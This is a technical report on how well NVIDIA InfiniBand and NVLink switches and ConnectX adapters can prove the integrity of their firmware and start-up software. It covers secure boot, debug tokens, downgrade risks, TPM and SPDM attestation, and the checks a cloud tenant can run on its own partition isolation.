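The update check is only as trustworthy as the firmware that performs it. If an attacker has already replaced that firmware, the replacement can accept whatever the attacker sends. It can also discard a genuine update and report the new version number anyway, so the operator could install every security patch on schedule without any of them taking effect.

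An attacker might install false firmware by exploiting a flaw in the genuine version, or by writing to the flash chip with physical access. For example, NVIDIA's recovery procedure for an adapter with a lost Secure Host key requires a technician to fit a jumper that makes the flash memory seem absent, restart the machine and write the firmware again. The firmware that normally blocks direct writes is not running during this procedure. The QM9790 has a service connector on its front panel for I2C, a simple bus that links chips on a board. NVIDIA's tools can reach some devices over I2C, so an operator should treat that port as sensitive too.

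Secure boot checks the firmware's signature every time the device starts. The first check has to come from code that an attacker cannot rewrite, usually a small program fixed in the chip at manufacture. That program verifies the firmware in flash memory before running it. An attacker might still write false firmware to the flash memory, but the device should not run it.

Secure boot does not protect a device that is already running. If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over the firmware in memory, the next start-up check may remove the attacker's code, but a switch may not restart for months.

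### How an NVOS switch starts

The control processor has its own start-up chain. NVIDIA's *TPM*, a page of the NVOS manual, gives the order as UEFI, Shim, GRUB and then the kernel. UEFI is the start-up firmware, and Shim is a small program that lets a Linux vendor use its own keys. GRUB is the bootloader, which offers a choice of systems to start. The kernel is the core of the operating system. At each stage, the running program also measures the next one and stores the result in a security chip. These measurements are useful as evidence but do not stop bad code from starting.

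NVIDIA does not name the signers. The last column of this table is an inference from the way most Linux systems use these programs:

| Stage | What normally checks it | Probable signer |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI | A root of trust in hardware, if the switch has one | NVIDIA or the supplier of the UEFI firmware |
| Shim | UEFI | Microsoft, or NVIDIA if it installed its own keys in UEFI |
| GRUB | Shim | NVIDIA |
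| Kernel | GRUB, with Shim's help | NVIDIA |
| Kernel modules, such as drivers | The kernel | NVIDIA |

The UFM appliance, a server that NVIDIA sells with its management software installed, offers some support for this inference. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot Activation and Deactivation* tells administrators to download NVIDIA's kernel-signing certificate and add it to the Machine Owner Key database, a list of extra keys that Shim accepts. They can then turn secure boot on, but they can also turn it off, so the operator decides whether to use it on a server that may run the subnet manager for a whole fabric.

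The Machine Owner Key list could also be a weak point on a switch. If NVOS lets administrators add to the list, an administrator or an intruder at the console could add their own key and start a kernel signed with it. NVIDIA's description of NVOS start-up does not cover whether administrators can add keys.

The larger gap is above the kernel. NVIDIA's *Security*, another page of the NVOS manual, describes secure boot as verifying the bootloader, kernel and kernel modules. It doesn't list ordinary programs, including the ones that accept logins and apply an administrator's settings. Linux can refuse to run programs that don't match an approved list, but NVIDIA leaves this feature off in NVOS to avoid slowing the system. An intruder with full administrative rights could probably replace one of these programs and restart the switch without failing any secure boot check.

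It is also unclear whether the installer on NVOS switches checks the whole system image. The installer, an open-source program called ONIE, can fetch the image from a web server, an FTP server or a USB drive. On a switch with no operating system, it can get the image's address automatically from a server on the management network. NVIDIA's examples use plain HTTP, which does not protect a file in transit, and the installation steps do not mention a signature. If nothing checks the image as a whole, an attacker could combine NVIDIA's genuine kernel with altered programs. The installer may make such a check without NVIDIA mentioning it, so operators should ask NVIDIA before relying on it.

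### Debug tokens

Engineers sometimes need to look inside a faulty device, but the restrictions that keep attackers out would stop them too. NVIDIA's solution is a token, a small signed file that unlocks certain functions. According to NVIDIA, a program writes a request for a particular device, someone signs it on "a dedicated signing server", and an administrator applies the signed token.

One kind, the CS token, unlocks several diagnostic commands on adapters with secure firmware. The tools can then write to hardware registers that are otherwise read-only, and can read and change the stored state of a queue pair. Judging by their names, other unlocked commands appear to read host memory and received packets. An operator's engineer with such a token could probably observe a tenant's data at the adapter.

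Another kind is the DBG token. An administrator must supply a debug firmware file to create a request for one. The token presumably lets the device run that firmware, which may lack some of the normal restrictions.

The tools can create both kinds of token for switches as well as adapters. The Quantum-2 release that introduced secure firmware also introduced a "remote debug token", but NVIDIA has not published a list of what a token unlocks on a switch. A switch handles many tenants' packets, so the same powers could expose more data there than on one adapter.

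Some newer tokens are "challenge based", which normally means that the device issues a random value that the signed token must contain, so nobody can reuse an old token or move it to another device. The tools can also prepare requests for all of a host's devices at once and apply the signed tokens automatically. This helps with large repair jobs, but it also lets one batch of signatures weaken many devices.

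Tokens work within the signature system, since each one needs an approved signature too. But they complicate what the system guarantees, because a switch with a token can run unaltered NVIDIA firmware and still allow access that its normal settings forbid.

### Other people's keys

The 4.18 manual describes how customers can sign firmware with their own keys. The customer replaces the eight public keys in the file, changes the forbidden versions if necessary and signs the result. Each public key has settings for what it may approve. In NVIDIA's example, the key can approve firmware but apparently not CS tokens.

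This gives a careful operator more control, because a device with only the operator's keys would reject a file that NVIDIA had signed but the operator had not tested yet. But the signature then comes from the operator, so it gives a tenant no evidence that the operator has not tampered with the firmware.

An operator can't do this to just any device, because the firmware already on it accepts only its existing keys and so should reject the first file signed with a new one. The customer presumably needs NVIDIA's help, or devices that arrive without the restriction. NVIDIA may also have changed the procedure since version 4.18, which describes it only for adapters. For unmanaged switches, NVIDIA offers customised firmware to OEMs, companies that sell the hardware under their own names, but does not say who signs it.

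Development keys are a related risk because vendors use them to sign test versions and normally guard them less strictly than the keys for released products. One of NVIDIA's sample queries, for 2017 firmware, returns the security attributes "secure-fw, dev", while a sample for 2025 firmware returns only "secure-fw". The "dev" attribute probably indicates a development version, and an operator should investigate if it appears on a production device.

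According to the older manual, some security types permit "legacy flash access commands". On those devices, flint has an option that installs firmware without requiring a signature. The 4.36 manual lists this option as unsupported on secure firmware. An operator with older equipment should check whether its devices accept unsigned firmware, since the label "secure firmware" may not rule it out.

### Going back to an old version

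A signature normally doesn't expire, so it remains valid even if someone later finds a flaw in the firmware version NVIDIA signed. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can try to install that old version and then exploit the flaw.

The forbidden list is meant to prevent this. In NVIDIA's example for adapters, the list has room for 32 individual versions and a field for the minimum allowed version. The example sets that field to zero, presumably meaning there is no minimum. Because the list comes with the firmware, it can stop a device from returning to a bad version, but it doesn't protect a device that is still running one.

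A minimum version is less useful than it seems, because NVIDIA maintains several lines of firmware at once. NVIDIA (2025) released version 31.2012.2510 for Quantum-2 in October 2025 as a long-term support release, part of a line that can receive security patches for up to three years. By then it had already published several versions with higher numbers:

| Version | Available by |
|---|---|
| 31.2012.3008, 31.2012.3040 and 31.2012.4036 | August 2025 |
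| 31.2014.1090, 31.2014.2084, 31.2014.3062 and 31.2014.4044 | August 2025 |
| 31.2012.2510 (long-term support) | October 2025 |

Suppose the October release fixed a flaw that all earlier versions shared. Setting the minimum version to 31.2012.2510 would still allow the seven older versions with higher numbers, and any minimum high enough to exclude all seven would also exclude the October release. NVIDIA would have to put each of the seven on the forbidden list, assuming that Quantum-2 switches use the same kind of list as adapters.

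NVIDIA's tools also support timestamps, which make a device reject firmware older than a recorded date. NVIDIA describes this feature for adapters that several hosts share. An administrator could bypass the check by resetting the device's timestamp with one command.

NVIDIA treats downgrading NVOS as routine maintenance and gives instructions for it. The switch also keeps two systems on separate disk partitions so that it can start the second if the first becomes corrupted. Operators need these options because a new release can fail in ways that testing missed. But if the second partition holds an old version, an intruder who damages the first could make the switch start the old version at the next restart. Secure boot would normally allow this, because the old version is also signed. An operator who has fixed the August 2026 login flaw should therefore update or remove the old copy too.

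### What a valid signature tells a customer

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. If the key belongs to NVIDIA and nobody has stolen it, the code came from NVIDIA and nobody has changed it since. This helps protect against an intruder who writes their own firmware, or a supplier who tampers with a switch before delivery.

A valid signature is weak evidence that the code is safe. The NVOS versions with this year's security flaws were official releases and would have passed a signature check, just as the repaired versions would. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of its switch firmware, so outsiders cannot easily look for flaws or confirm that the firmware file matches the code its engineers reviewed.

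The signature also does not prove an operator's statement about which version a switch runs. If the operator names a patched version but the switch runs an older one, both versions have valid signatures. The version number inside a signed file is reliable, but a customer who receives only the number has to trust whoever reported it.

The signature also doesn't cover the settings that matter most for separating tenants, because the subnet manager writes them after the switch starts. A switch with perfect firmware will still apply an empty M_Key or a partition list that includes the wrong server. The detour through device X described earlier would work even if every switch ran genuine, fully patched firmware.

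### Independent certification

An outside laboratory could examine the parts that customers cannot. The best-known framework for this is Common Criteria, an international standard under which a laboratory evaluates a product against a document called a security target. That document defines which functions the evaluation covers, so two certified products may have had very different examinations.

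No Common Criteria certificate for an NVIDIA InfiniBand switch appears to be public. NVIDIA has certificates for other products, so it has experience with the process. For example, sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* describes a certificate at level EAL4+ for software from the company's vehicle platform.

Two older approvals do not cover the security of Mellanox's InfiniBand switches. SII-QCD, an Israeli certification body, confirmed in its *Certificate* (2018) that Mellanox managed information security according to the ISO 27001 standard. The certificate covered only the company's business processes and the computer systems behind them, and it expired in June 2020. Mellanox (2015) announced that the US Defense Information Systems Agency had approved its SwitchX switches for military networks, but those were Ethernet switches running at 10 and 40 gigabits per second.

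Cisco's Nexus 9000 Ethernet switches are an example of what a certificate could add. Cisco's security target (2025) includes requirements for trusted updates, self-tests, administrator logins and audit records. TrustCB's *Certification Report* (2025) reports the outcome of evaluating these switches with version 10.4(5)(M) of their operating system. Cisco sponsored the evaluation, which is normal under Common Criteria.

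A similar certificate for an InfiniBand switch would answer some of the open questions about update checks and keys. It might still reveal little about tenant separation, because Cisco's target covers only the functions that protect the switch itself, not its many networking functions. An evaluation would be much more useful to InfiniBand customers if it also tested whether the switch enforces partition keys and rejects management packets with wrong keys, and whether it still does both when someone applies a debug token.

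## What can an InfiniBand switch prove about its own software?

A switch checks its software's signatures internally as it starts, so an outsider has to trust the operator's claim that the checks passed. Remote attestation gives the outsider some evidence. The switch records a hash of each program before running it, a security chip signs the record, and the outsider compares the record with known good values. InfiniBand switches that run NVOS, NVIDIA's newer switch operating system, can do this for the start-up software on their control processor. The signed record does not include the forwarding tables or partition keys that keep tenants separate.

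### How a switch builds up a measurement

The security chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It contains numbered registers, each of which holds one hash. Software on the switch can't write a value of its choice to the registers used at start-up. It can only give the TPM a new measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there. NVIDIA gives the standard formula for this update, and NVOS uses it with the SHA-384 hash function:

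new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new measurement)

Register 4 covers the programs that load the operating system. It starts as 384 zero bits. UEFI, the start-up firmware, adds the first measurement, and each later program in the chain measures the next:

| Step | Program that measures | Program measured | Register 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | None | None | R0 = 384 zeros |
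| 1 | UEFI | Shim | R1 = SHA-384(R0 followed by Shim's hash) |
| 2 | Shim | GRUB | R2 = SHA-384(R1 followed by GRUB's hash) |
| 3 | GRUB | Kernel | R3 = SHA-384(R2 followed by the kernel's hash) |

Small numbers show why this is hard to cheat. Suppose that, instead of using SHA-384, the chip multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. An attacker has altered GRUB, so its measurement is 46 instead of 45:

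| Program | Measurement | Register with genuine GRUB | Register with altered GRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0 |
| Shim | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GRUB | 45 or 46 | 68 | 69 |
| Kernel | 78 | 79 | 89 |

Shim measures GRUB before GRUB runs, so an altered GRUB cannot prevent the change from 68 to 69. It could still report a false measurement for the kernel. In this toy formula, reporting 68 instead of 78 would bring the register back to 79 and hide the attack. Nobody has published a practical way to find a false measurement that produces a chosen result with SHA-384.

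In practice, the register usually receives a few other entries, such as a marker for when the firmware hands over to the bootloader. A verifier therefore has to follow the switch's log of measurements rather than assume there are exactly three.

### From the register to a quote

A TPM quote is a signed statement about the values in selected registers. Getting one from a switch takes several steps:

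1. The verifier, a person or program outside the switch, chooses a random number as a challenge.
2. An administrator gives the switch this challenge and a list of registers.
3. The TPM signs a hash of the registers' values together with the challenge. Its private key never leaves the chip.
4. The administrator uploads the resulting files to the verifier's server.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the challenge and the register values.
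6. The verifier compares those values with the ones it expects for that release of NVOS.

Without a challenge, a dishonest operator could save a quote from a day when the switch ran genuine software and present it again after changing the software. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, a challenge can have up to 512 bits, but the example on the same page uses "12". There are only 256 challenges with two hexadecimal digits, so an operator could collect a quote for each one in advance. A verifier should use a long random value and reject any quote that doesn't contain it. The second step is easy to forget because the open-source program described in *tpm2_checkquote(1)* always checks the signature, but checks the challenge and the register values only if the user supplies them.

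An administrator can upload four files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| quotes.json | The quote and its signature |
| IAK.crt | The certificate for the TPM's signing key |
| oIAK.crt | A certificate that the switch's owner has imported |
| event_log.bin | The list of measurements made during start-up |

The event log is not itself signed, but a verifier can detect changes to it by starting each register at its initial value, repeating the update for every entry and checking the results against the signed quote. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* listed no way to get the log. A quote normally contains one hash for all the selected registers, so a verifier without the log could detect that something had changed but would have had trouble finding out what.

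### What the registers cover

NVIDIA documents three registers for start-up on its InfiniBand switches:

| Register | What it covers | What makes the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The platform firmware (UEFI) | UEFI |
| 4 | Shim, GRUB and the kernel | Each program measures the next |
| 7 | The secure boot policy, including the certificates that verified each program | UEFI and Shim |

If an intruder got a false kernel past secure boot by adding their own key to Shim's list, register 7 would include the intruder's certificate, so its value would no longer match that of an untouched switch.

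Register 0 alone can't prove that UEFI is genuine, because UEFI measures itself. If an attacker has replaced UEFI, the replacement can give the TPM the hash of the genuine version. It can also send a false measurement of Shim, so registers 4 and 7 would look normal too. The quote is reliable only if something outside UEFI checks UEFI before it runs. The root of trust in Quantum-X800 switches may do this.

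It is also unclear whether an administrator can request register 0, because the command's documentation gives the permitted range as 1 to 30. This is probably a mistake in the documentation. The upper limit looks wrong too, since the registers of a standard TPM run from 0 to 23. The manual for NVLink switches gives the same range, also on a page called *TPM Commands*, although NVIDIA relies on register 0 for those switches. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists it among the registers for which a verifier can get reference values. But NVIDIA has not published an example of a quote that includes register 0, and the software might reject the request. An operator can find out by trying the command on one switch.

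If the command does reject it, newer versions of NVOS offer an indirect way to check register 0. They can keep a second log, of programs that run after start-up, and protect it with register 10. NVIDIA says the first entry in this log is a combined hash of the early registers, typically 0 to 7. A verifier could calculate those eight values from the start-up log, combine them and compare the result with the entry. If the two match and the quote for register 10 is valid, the verifier has confirmed the value of register 0 without requesting it.

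### Who can request a quote, and whose key signs it

An administrator can request a quote with an NVOS command or a web request to the NVOS API. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* specifies that the API for the switches in its GB200 systems is on the management network and requires a login. InfiniBand switches use the same commands, so the same restrictions probably apply. A tenant would therefore need the operator to request the quote and pass it on.

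The key that signs quotes is called the Initial Attestation Key (IAK). NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the certificates behind it:

1. NVIDIA's root authority certifies an intermediate authority for TPM identities.
2. That authority certifies one at each factory.
3. The factory's authority certifies the IAK in each switch.

A verifier who trusts NVIDIA's root certificate can conclude that the signature came from a TPM that NVIDIA set up. The TPM's manufacturer certifies a different key, which can only decrypt and so cannot sign quotes.

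NVIDIA wrote this description for NVLink switch trays. The InfiniBand manual names the certificate file but not the certificate authorities in its chain. The chain is probably the same for InfiniBand switches, and a verifier could confirm this by reading the issuer's name in the certificate.

The owner can also import its own certificate, which might suit an operator that wants its internal systems to recognise only switches it has registered. An outside verifier should use NVIDIA's certificate instead, because relying on the owner's certificate means trusting the owner to be honest.

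Neither certificate shows where a switch is. A dishonest operator could forward the verifier's challenge to an unmodified switch in a storeroom and return that switch's quote, which would contain the fresh challenge and a valid signature. To rule this out, the verifier needs a reliable record of which key belongs to which switch and a way to confirm that the switch is on the tenant's path.

### Where the expected values come from

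A quote is useful only if the verifier knows what the registers should contain. In *TPM Reference Measurements*, NVIDIA promises reference values for each release, but only for registers whose values are the same on every unit. On NVLink switch trays, that means registers 0 and 7. NVIDIA gives no reference value for register 4, even though it covers the kernel, and does not explain why.

The situation is less clear for InfiniBand switches. The newest manual describes a signed manifest that comes with each applicable NVOS release and contains reference values for attestation. It explains how to use the manifest to check programs that run after start-up, but does not specify whether the manifest also contains values for registers 0, 4 and 7.

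NVIDIA also runs a public online service for reference values. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists four device families in the service: the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters, and BlueField-3, an adapter with its own processor. It lists no Quantum switches. A sample query in IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, from April 2025, returned an entry whose name begins with "NV_SWITCH_BIOS". That probably refers to NVSwitch, the chip in NVLink switches, because the same page describes the service as covering GPU and NPU products.

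An operator can make up for missing values in two ways. It can install NVOS on one switch, record the registers and expect the same values from every other switch of that model. This finds a switch that differs from the rest, but not a fault that all the switches share. A better method is to take Shim, GRUB and the kernel from NVIDIA's installation image, hash them and look for the results in the start-up log. The operator would have to hash the files exactly as the switch does, which takes some expertise.

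### Changes after start-up

Registers 0, 4 and 7 record how the switch started. If an intruder breaks in a month later and replaces a program, those registers keep their old values, so a new quote of them doesn't show the change.

NVIDIA recently added a partial answer, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The setting first appeared in NVOS version 25.03.0724, according to NVIDIA's *Security Commands*. Operators still running 25.02.8008, whose manual came out in April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), therefore do not have it.

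With IMA on, the kernel hashes each program before running it. It also hashes shared libraries, kernel modules and the firmware it loads onto network cards. It writes each hash to a log and adds it to register 10. If an intruder replaced the program that accepts logins, the earlier registers would not show the change, but the log would contain the replacement's hash. The intruder could not remove that hash from register 10 without restarting the switch.

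NVIDIA supplies a list of approved file hashes with the release, and a verifier then makes three comparisons:

| What the verifier compares | With what | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the approved list | The value in NVIDIA's signed manifest | Nobody has changed the list |
| The result of replaying the log | Register 10 in the signed quote | Nobody has changed the log |
| Each file in the log | The approved list | The switch ran only approved files |

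The verifier has to replay the log because register 10 has no single correct value. Its value depends on the order in which programs start, which may vary each time.

IMA is off by default, and turning it on requires a restart. NVIDIA leaves customers to build or buy the verifier, so a switch can produce good evidence that nobody checks. The switch only records files and does not block those missing from the approved list, although the commands page describes the setting as "full IMA policy enforcement".

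Some attacks would also leave no trace in the log. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a genuine program and takes it over in memory, the file on disk still has the right hash. NVIDIA does not list ordinary settings files among the measured items, so the log would not reveal a changed password rule or a new login account. An intruder with administrator rights could also turn IMA off and restart the switch, so a verifier should treat a missing log as a failed check.

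### Same quote, different routes

In the earlier example of a redirected route, Spine 2 sent host B's traffic through device X, which could read and alter it. Suppose both spine switches are the same model and run the same NVOS release. A verifier sends each one a challenge and requests registers 0, 4 and 7.

| | Spine 1 | Spine 2 | Covered by the quote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI, Shim, GRUB and kernel | Genuine | Genuine | Yes |
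| Values of registers 0, 4 and 7 | Same | Same | Yes |
| Output port for LID 12 (host B) | 2, to Leaf 2 | 30, to device X | No |
| Management key (M_Key) | Set by the manager | Set by the manager | No |

The two quotes have different challenges and signatures, but their register values are identical and both pass. Spine 2 has reported its software accurately, and that software is working correctly. The switch forwards packets to X because the subnet manager put port 30 in its table.

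The quote doesn't cover the forwarding table, partition tables or management keys. The subnet manager writes these to the switching chip after start-up, and NVIDIA's description of the TPM registers doesn't mention recording them there. A leaf switch could therefore let someone else's server into a tenant's partition without any change to the switch's quote.

The quote also doesn't identify the subnet manager, so a verifier couldn't tell from it that the settings came from an intruder with a copied M_Key. If the manager runs on the switch, IMA could show that the program is NVIDIA's own, but its log would still not include the partition list the program reads.

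The three registers, as NVIDIA describes them, also don't cover the switching chip's own firmware, which enforces the partition checks. IMA might record a firmware file that the kernel loads, but the manual mentions only firmware for network cards. An intruder who altered the switching chip's firmware but left the control processor alone might therefore pass every documented check.

NVIDIA's design leaves out the configuration, as is normal for network equipment. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a general workflow for attesting routers and switches, and it too concerns the firmware and software installed on the device.

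Adding the forwarding tables would be harder than adding another program. NVIDIA can publish one correct hash for a kernel, but every fabric has different tables, and they change whenever a link fails. The expected values would have to come from the subnet manager, which is the program the verifier wants to check. A switch could instead sign a copy of its table, and the verifier could test it against a rule, such as one forbidding routes through unlisted devices. NVIDIA does not document such a feature.

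### What NVLink switches add

NVIDIA's NVLink switches connect GPUs within a rack, and those in GB200 systems provide more evidence than its InfiniBand switches do. As well as the TPM, each switch tray has separate security chips called external roots of trust. Each one holds its own signing key and measures the firmware of one component. According to NVIDIA, they cover these parts:

| Part of the tray | What its root of trust measures |
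|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller | The controller's firmware |
| FPGA, a programmable logic chip | The chip's configuration |
| Control processor | The UEFI firmware |
| Two NVSwitch chips, each with its own entry | The switching firmware |

Each of these parts has two flash memories for its firmware, and the root of trust measures both, along with its own firmware. Altered code hidden in the spare copy would therefore change the result. The board controller collects the signed measurements through the standard SPDM protocol. A verifier can get them from the board controller or from NVOS, neither of which can forge them, because the signing keys stay in the security chips.

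This fills two of the gaps on the InfiniBand side. A separate chip measures UEFI, so the verifier doesn't depend on UEFI's measurement of itself. The switching firmware also gets a signed measurement, which would reveal if an intruder had taken over NVOS and installed false firmware on an NVSwitch chip.

The commands in NVIDIA's *SPDM Commands* let an administrator request measurements from any of the five roots of trust. The verifier can include a 256-bit challenge with the request. If it doesn't, the board controller generates one, and the verifier has no proof that the measurements are recent.

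Reference values are also more complete, since NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes signed values for all these parts. The values apply only when both flash memories contain the same version, so a switch could fail the comparison halfway through a legitimate update. Operators would need to allow for this to avoid false alarms during upgrades.

On the NVLink side too, the roots of trust measure firmware but not routes or other settings, so two trays with identical firmware could still have different configurations.

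### Is the gap real?

NVIDIA's latest documentation supports the contrast. The attestation chapter of its NVLink manual, *Attestation* (2026), has sections on both SPDM and the TPM. The InfiniBand manual's chapter, also titled *Attestation* (2026) and updated in June, has only the TPM section.

NVIDIA also publishes a separate guide to attestation for its networking devices, but the device lists in versions 5.0 and 6.0 don't include a Quantum chip. The introduction to version 5.0 (March 2026), NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, lists the NVLink 6 switch chip, BlueField-3 and three generations of ConnectX adapter. Version 6.0, the newest according to NVIDIA's *Document Revision History*, lists the same devices plus the external root of trust in *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*.

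NVIDIA's public documentation therefore has a gap, but the hardware may be able to do more than it describes. The external root of trust in the newer list is a general component that could be part of an InfiniBand switch. In principle, the root of trust for the switching chip in Quantum-X800 switches could sign a measurement of that chip's firmware, but NVIDIA has not documented a way for an operator to get a signed measurement.

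The older Quantum-2 switches, which are still common, appear to offer less. When IBTA (2025), the InfiniBand trade association, tested the managed version, the MQM9700, in May 2025, it ran version 3.10.4206 of Onyx, a Mellanox name for the MLNX-OS family of switch software. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a way to get a TPM quote from MLNX-OS.

| Switch | Evidence about start-up software | Signed measurement of switching-chip firmware |
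|---|---|---|
| Quantum-2, unmanaged | None documented | None documented |
| Quantum-2, managed, with MLNX-OS | None documented | None documented |
| InfiniBand switches with NVOS and a TPM | TPM quote, plus the IMA log on newer releases | None documented |
| GB200 NVLink switch tray | TPM quote, plus a separate measurement of UEFI | Yes |

Some managed Quantum-2 switches may be able to move to NVOS, since the NVOS manual includes an appendix on switching from MLNX-OS. They still might not be able to produce quotes, because the quote commands work only on hardware with a supported TPM. The unmanaged MQM9790 cannot move to NVOS, so any evidence about its firmware would have to come from the switching chip itself.

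## What can a tenant verify for itself?

A switch's TPM quote reaches a tenant only if the operator requests it and passes it on. A tenant with root access to its rented servers can gather evidence on its own by inspecting its adapters and sending test packets.

### The port's partition table

Linux shows the partition keys (P_Keys) of each adapter port as files, one for each position in the port's table. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, customers can rent virtual machines connected by InfiniBand. Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* tells them to read the first two keys, because some libraries that parallel programs use to exchange data must be given the key to use. The larger of the two is the tenant's own key, 0x800b in Microsoft's example.

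The top bit of 0x800b is set, so the port is a full member of partition 0x000b. Microsoft's rule of using the larger key also suggests that Azure makes its tenants limited members of the default partition, as NVIDIA recommends. The rule works if the tenant's key for that partition is 0x7fff, which marks a limited member, but a full member would hold 0xffff, the largest possible key, and following the rule would give the wrong one. A tenant of any provider can check its keys for 0xffff in seconds. This check would have exposed the 0xffff key that SemiAnalysis found on one rented fabric.

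According to Microsoft, a tenant's partition key stays the same for as long as its group of machines exists, and new tenants get different keys. An Azure tenant can therefore record its key and investigate any change. An unchanged key proves little, because the port's table lists the partitions it belongs to but not the other ports in them. If the operator added a stranger's server to partition 0x000b, the tenant's tables would stay the same.

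If the tenant rents a whole server, the operator would need altered adapter firmware or access to the operating system to falsify this reading. Some operators have that access. Nanos and colleagues found a provider whose own key gave it root access to every host in the cluster. If the tenant rents a virtual machine, the operator also controls the physical adapter and the software that divides it among virtual machines, so the tenant depends on the operator even for this check.

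### Reachability and speed

A tenant can use ibping to test whether its own servers can reach one another. Red Hat's *Configuring InfiniBand and RDMA networks* describes how an administrator starts ibping as a server on one host, then sends it 50 packets from another. A reply shows that a route exists and that the partition checks allowed the exchange.

A failed ibping test is harder to interpret, because ibping may not use the same P_Key as the tenant's programs. The tenant should also test with a program that explicitly selects its P_Key, as Microsoft's sample commands for measuring latency do.

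Tests among the tenant's own servers show that its partition connects them, but not that it keeps others out. Testing that requires a host outside the partition, so the tenant could rent a few servers under a second account and try to reach the first account's servers from them. SemiAnalysis used two tenants of its own in this way to demonstrate an attack on one provider's container platform. On InfiniBand, a successful connection would prove a leak between the two accounts, but a failed one would rule out a leak only for the ports tested.

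A tenant might also measure its network speed to detect interference, but other causes can produce the same slowdown. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran two tenants' programs on one adapter with a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The first program's rate fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second when the second opened 100 queue pairs, although the link was then carrying only about 38 in total. The new connections had pushed the first program's connection data out of the adapter's small on-chip memory, and Linux has no interface that shows how full that memory is. A tenant that shares an adapter could therefore blame the fabric for a problem inside its own server. A tenant that rents whole servers can at least rule out interference from another tenant on the same adapter.

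### Queries about the rest of the fabric

A tenant can learn about the switches by querying either the subnet administrator (SA) or the devices themselves. According to NVIDIA, the SA provides information including the fabric's topology and the switches' forwarding tables. In the earlier example of a redirected route, a tenant with access to those tables could see that Spine 2 sends host B's traffic to port 30 and could then ask what is connected there.

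Answers from the subnet administration (SA) service are unsigned, and each request contains the sender's address, so a dishonest operator could have the SA return a false table to one tenant and correct answers to everyone else.

Topology discovery does not depend on the SA. A program such as ibnetdiscover sends subnet management packets (SMPs) to the switches and adapters, and each device replies with its own details. If the management keys (M_Keys) permit reading, a tenant could use SMPs to get the forwarding table directly from Spine 2. This may be the most direct evidence about routes that a tenant can get on InfiniBand today, but it is weak because the replies are unsigned and a device on the link could alter them.

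### What an adapter can prove

A tenant has good reason to check an adapter when it first receives a server, because the previous tenant may have had root access too, and reinstalling the server's operating system may not remove a change made to the adapter. Nanos and colleagues give this warning about BlueField cards, which have their own processor and operating system. In early tests at a handful of providers, they found at least one host from which a tenant had an open link to the card's processor.

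The simplest check is to read the adapter's firmware version and compare it with the versions with known flaws. SemiAnalysis's free cmax program compares versions of several kinds of software for customers. SemiAnalysis found outdated firmware on the ConnectX adapters at one provider. But altered firmware could report any version.

Attestation is stronger evidence because the adapter signs it. NVIDIA's list of what a ConnectX-8 adapter's signed report contains includes a hash of the network firmware, its version, several hashes of its configuration and the status of any debug tokens. For each of three kinds of token, one bit records whether anyone has applied a token since the last reset, and another records whether one is in use now. All these bits are clear in the reference values, so a token would make the report fail a comparison with them. An older version of the list, 1.1.0, only reserved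 space for the token status, so a verifier should check which version the adapter uses.

According to NVIDIA, each time a ConnectX-7 adapter starts, its hardware root of trust and trusted internal code generate three new certificates containing hashes of the firmware and some of the hardware configuration. The adapter signs the report with the last certificate's private key. The certificates chain back to one stored in write-protected memory during production. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values, so the tenant relies on the same company for both the adapter's identity and the definition of correct firmware.

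The tenant may have trouble getting the report. NVIDIA introduced the feature on ConnectX-7 so that a server's baseboard management controller could check the adapter. NVIDIA's instructions for BlueField begin with the user logging in as root to the card's own management controller. A careful provider does not give tenants access to management controllers, and Nanos and colleagues list such access among the "bad designs" they found. The tenant would have to ask the operator to request the report.

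The report can still be useful, because its signature and a random challenge from the tenant rule out an altered or old report, as with a switch's quote. But the operator could forward the challenge to a clean adapter in another server, so the tenant needs a way to link the certificate to the adapter it is using.

Even then, the report covers only the tenant's end of the cable. NVIDIA's list for ConnectX-8 does not include the partition table, and an adapter cannot attest to what the switch at the other end does.

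### What the operator can supply

NVIDIA's Infra Controller also lets tenants create their own partitions and assign their ports to them. According to NVIDIA, the tenant then waits for a flag called configs_synced to become true, which means the memberships UFM reports match the tenant's request. The flag helps the tenant catch a failed or unfinished change, but it depends on UFM's own records.

The controller also counts the servers in partitions where they should not be. NVIDIA tells operators to investigate at once if the count is above zero. The count would interest tenants more than the flag does, but NVIDIA provides it as a metric for operators. An operator could publish it, though tenants would have no way to check it.

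UFM can also produce a security report, which NVIDIA says includes a "Security Health Score", based on an analysis of settings and logs, and advice on fixing any problems. NVIDIA calls the feature continuous verification, but according to its UFM manual, an administrator runs each report by clicking a button.

The programming interface for these reports shows what they check. According to NVIDIA, the program reads two settings files, can also examine the partitions, and returns errors, warnings and other information. In NVIDIA's sample, an M_Key protection level of 0 is an error, and a switch port with full membership in the default partition produces a warning. By default, the program skips the partition check and returns only errors, so an empty report does not mean the partitions are correct.

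The sample contains no signature, date or score. An operator could edit the report before sending it to a tenant, or correct the settings for the test and change them back afterwards. An honest operator could also unknowingly send a report that describes protections not yet in force, if an administrator has edited a settings file but not restarted the subnet manager. The report is useful for helping operators find their own mistakes, but a tenant should give it no more weight than any other statement by the operator.

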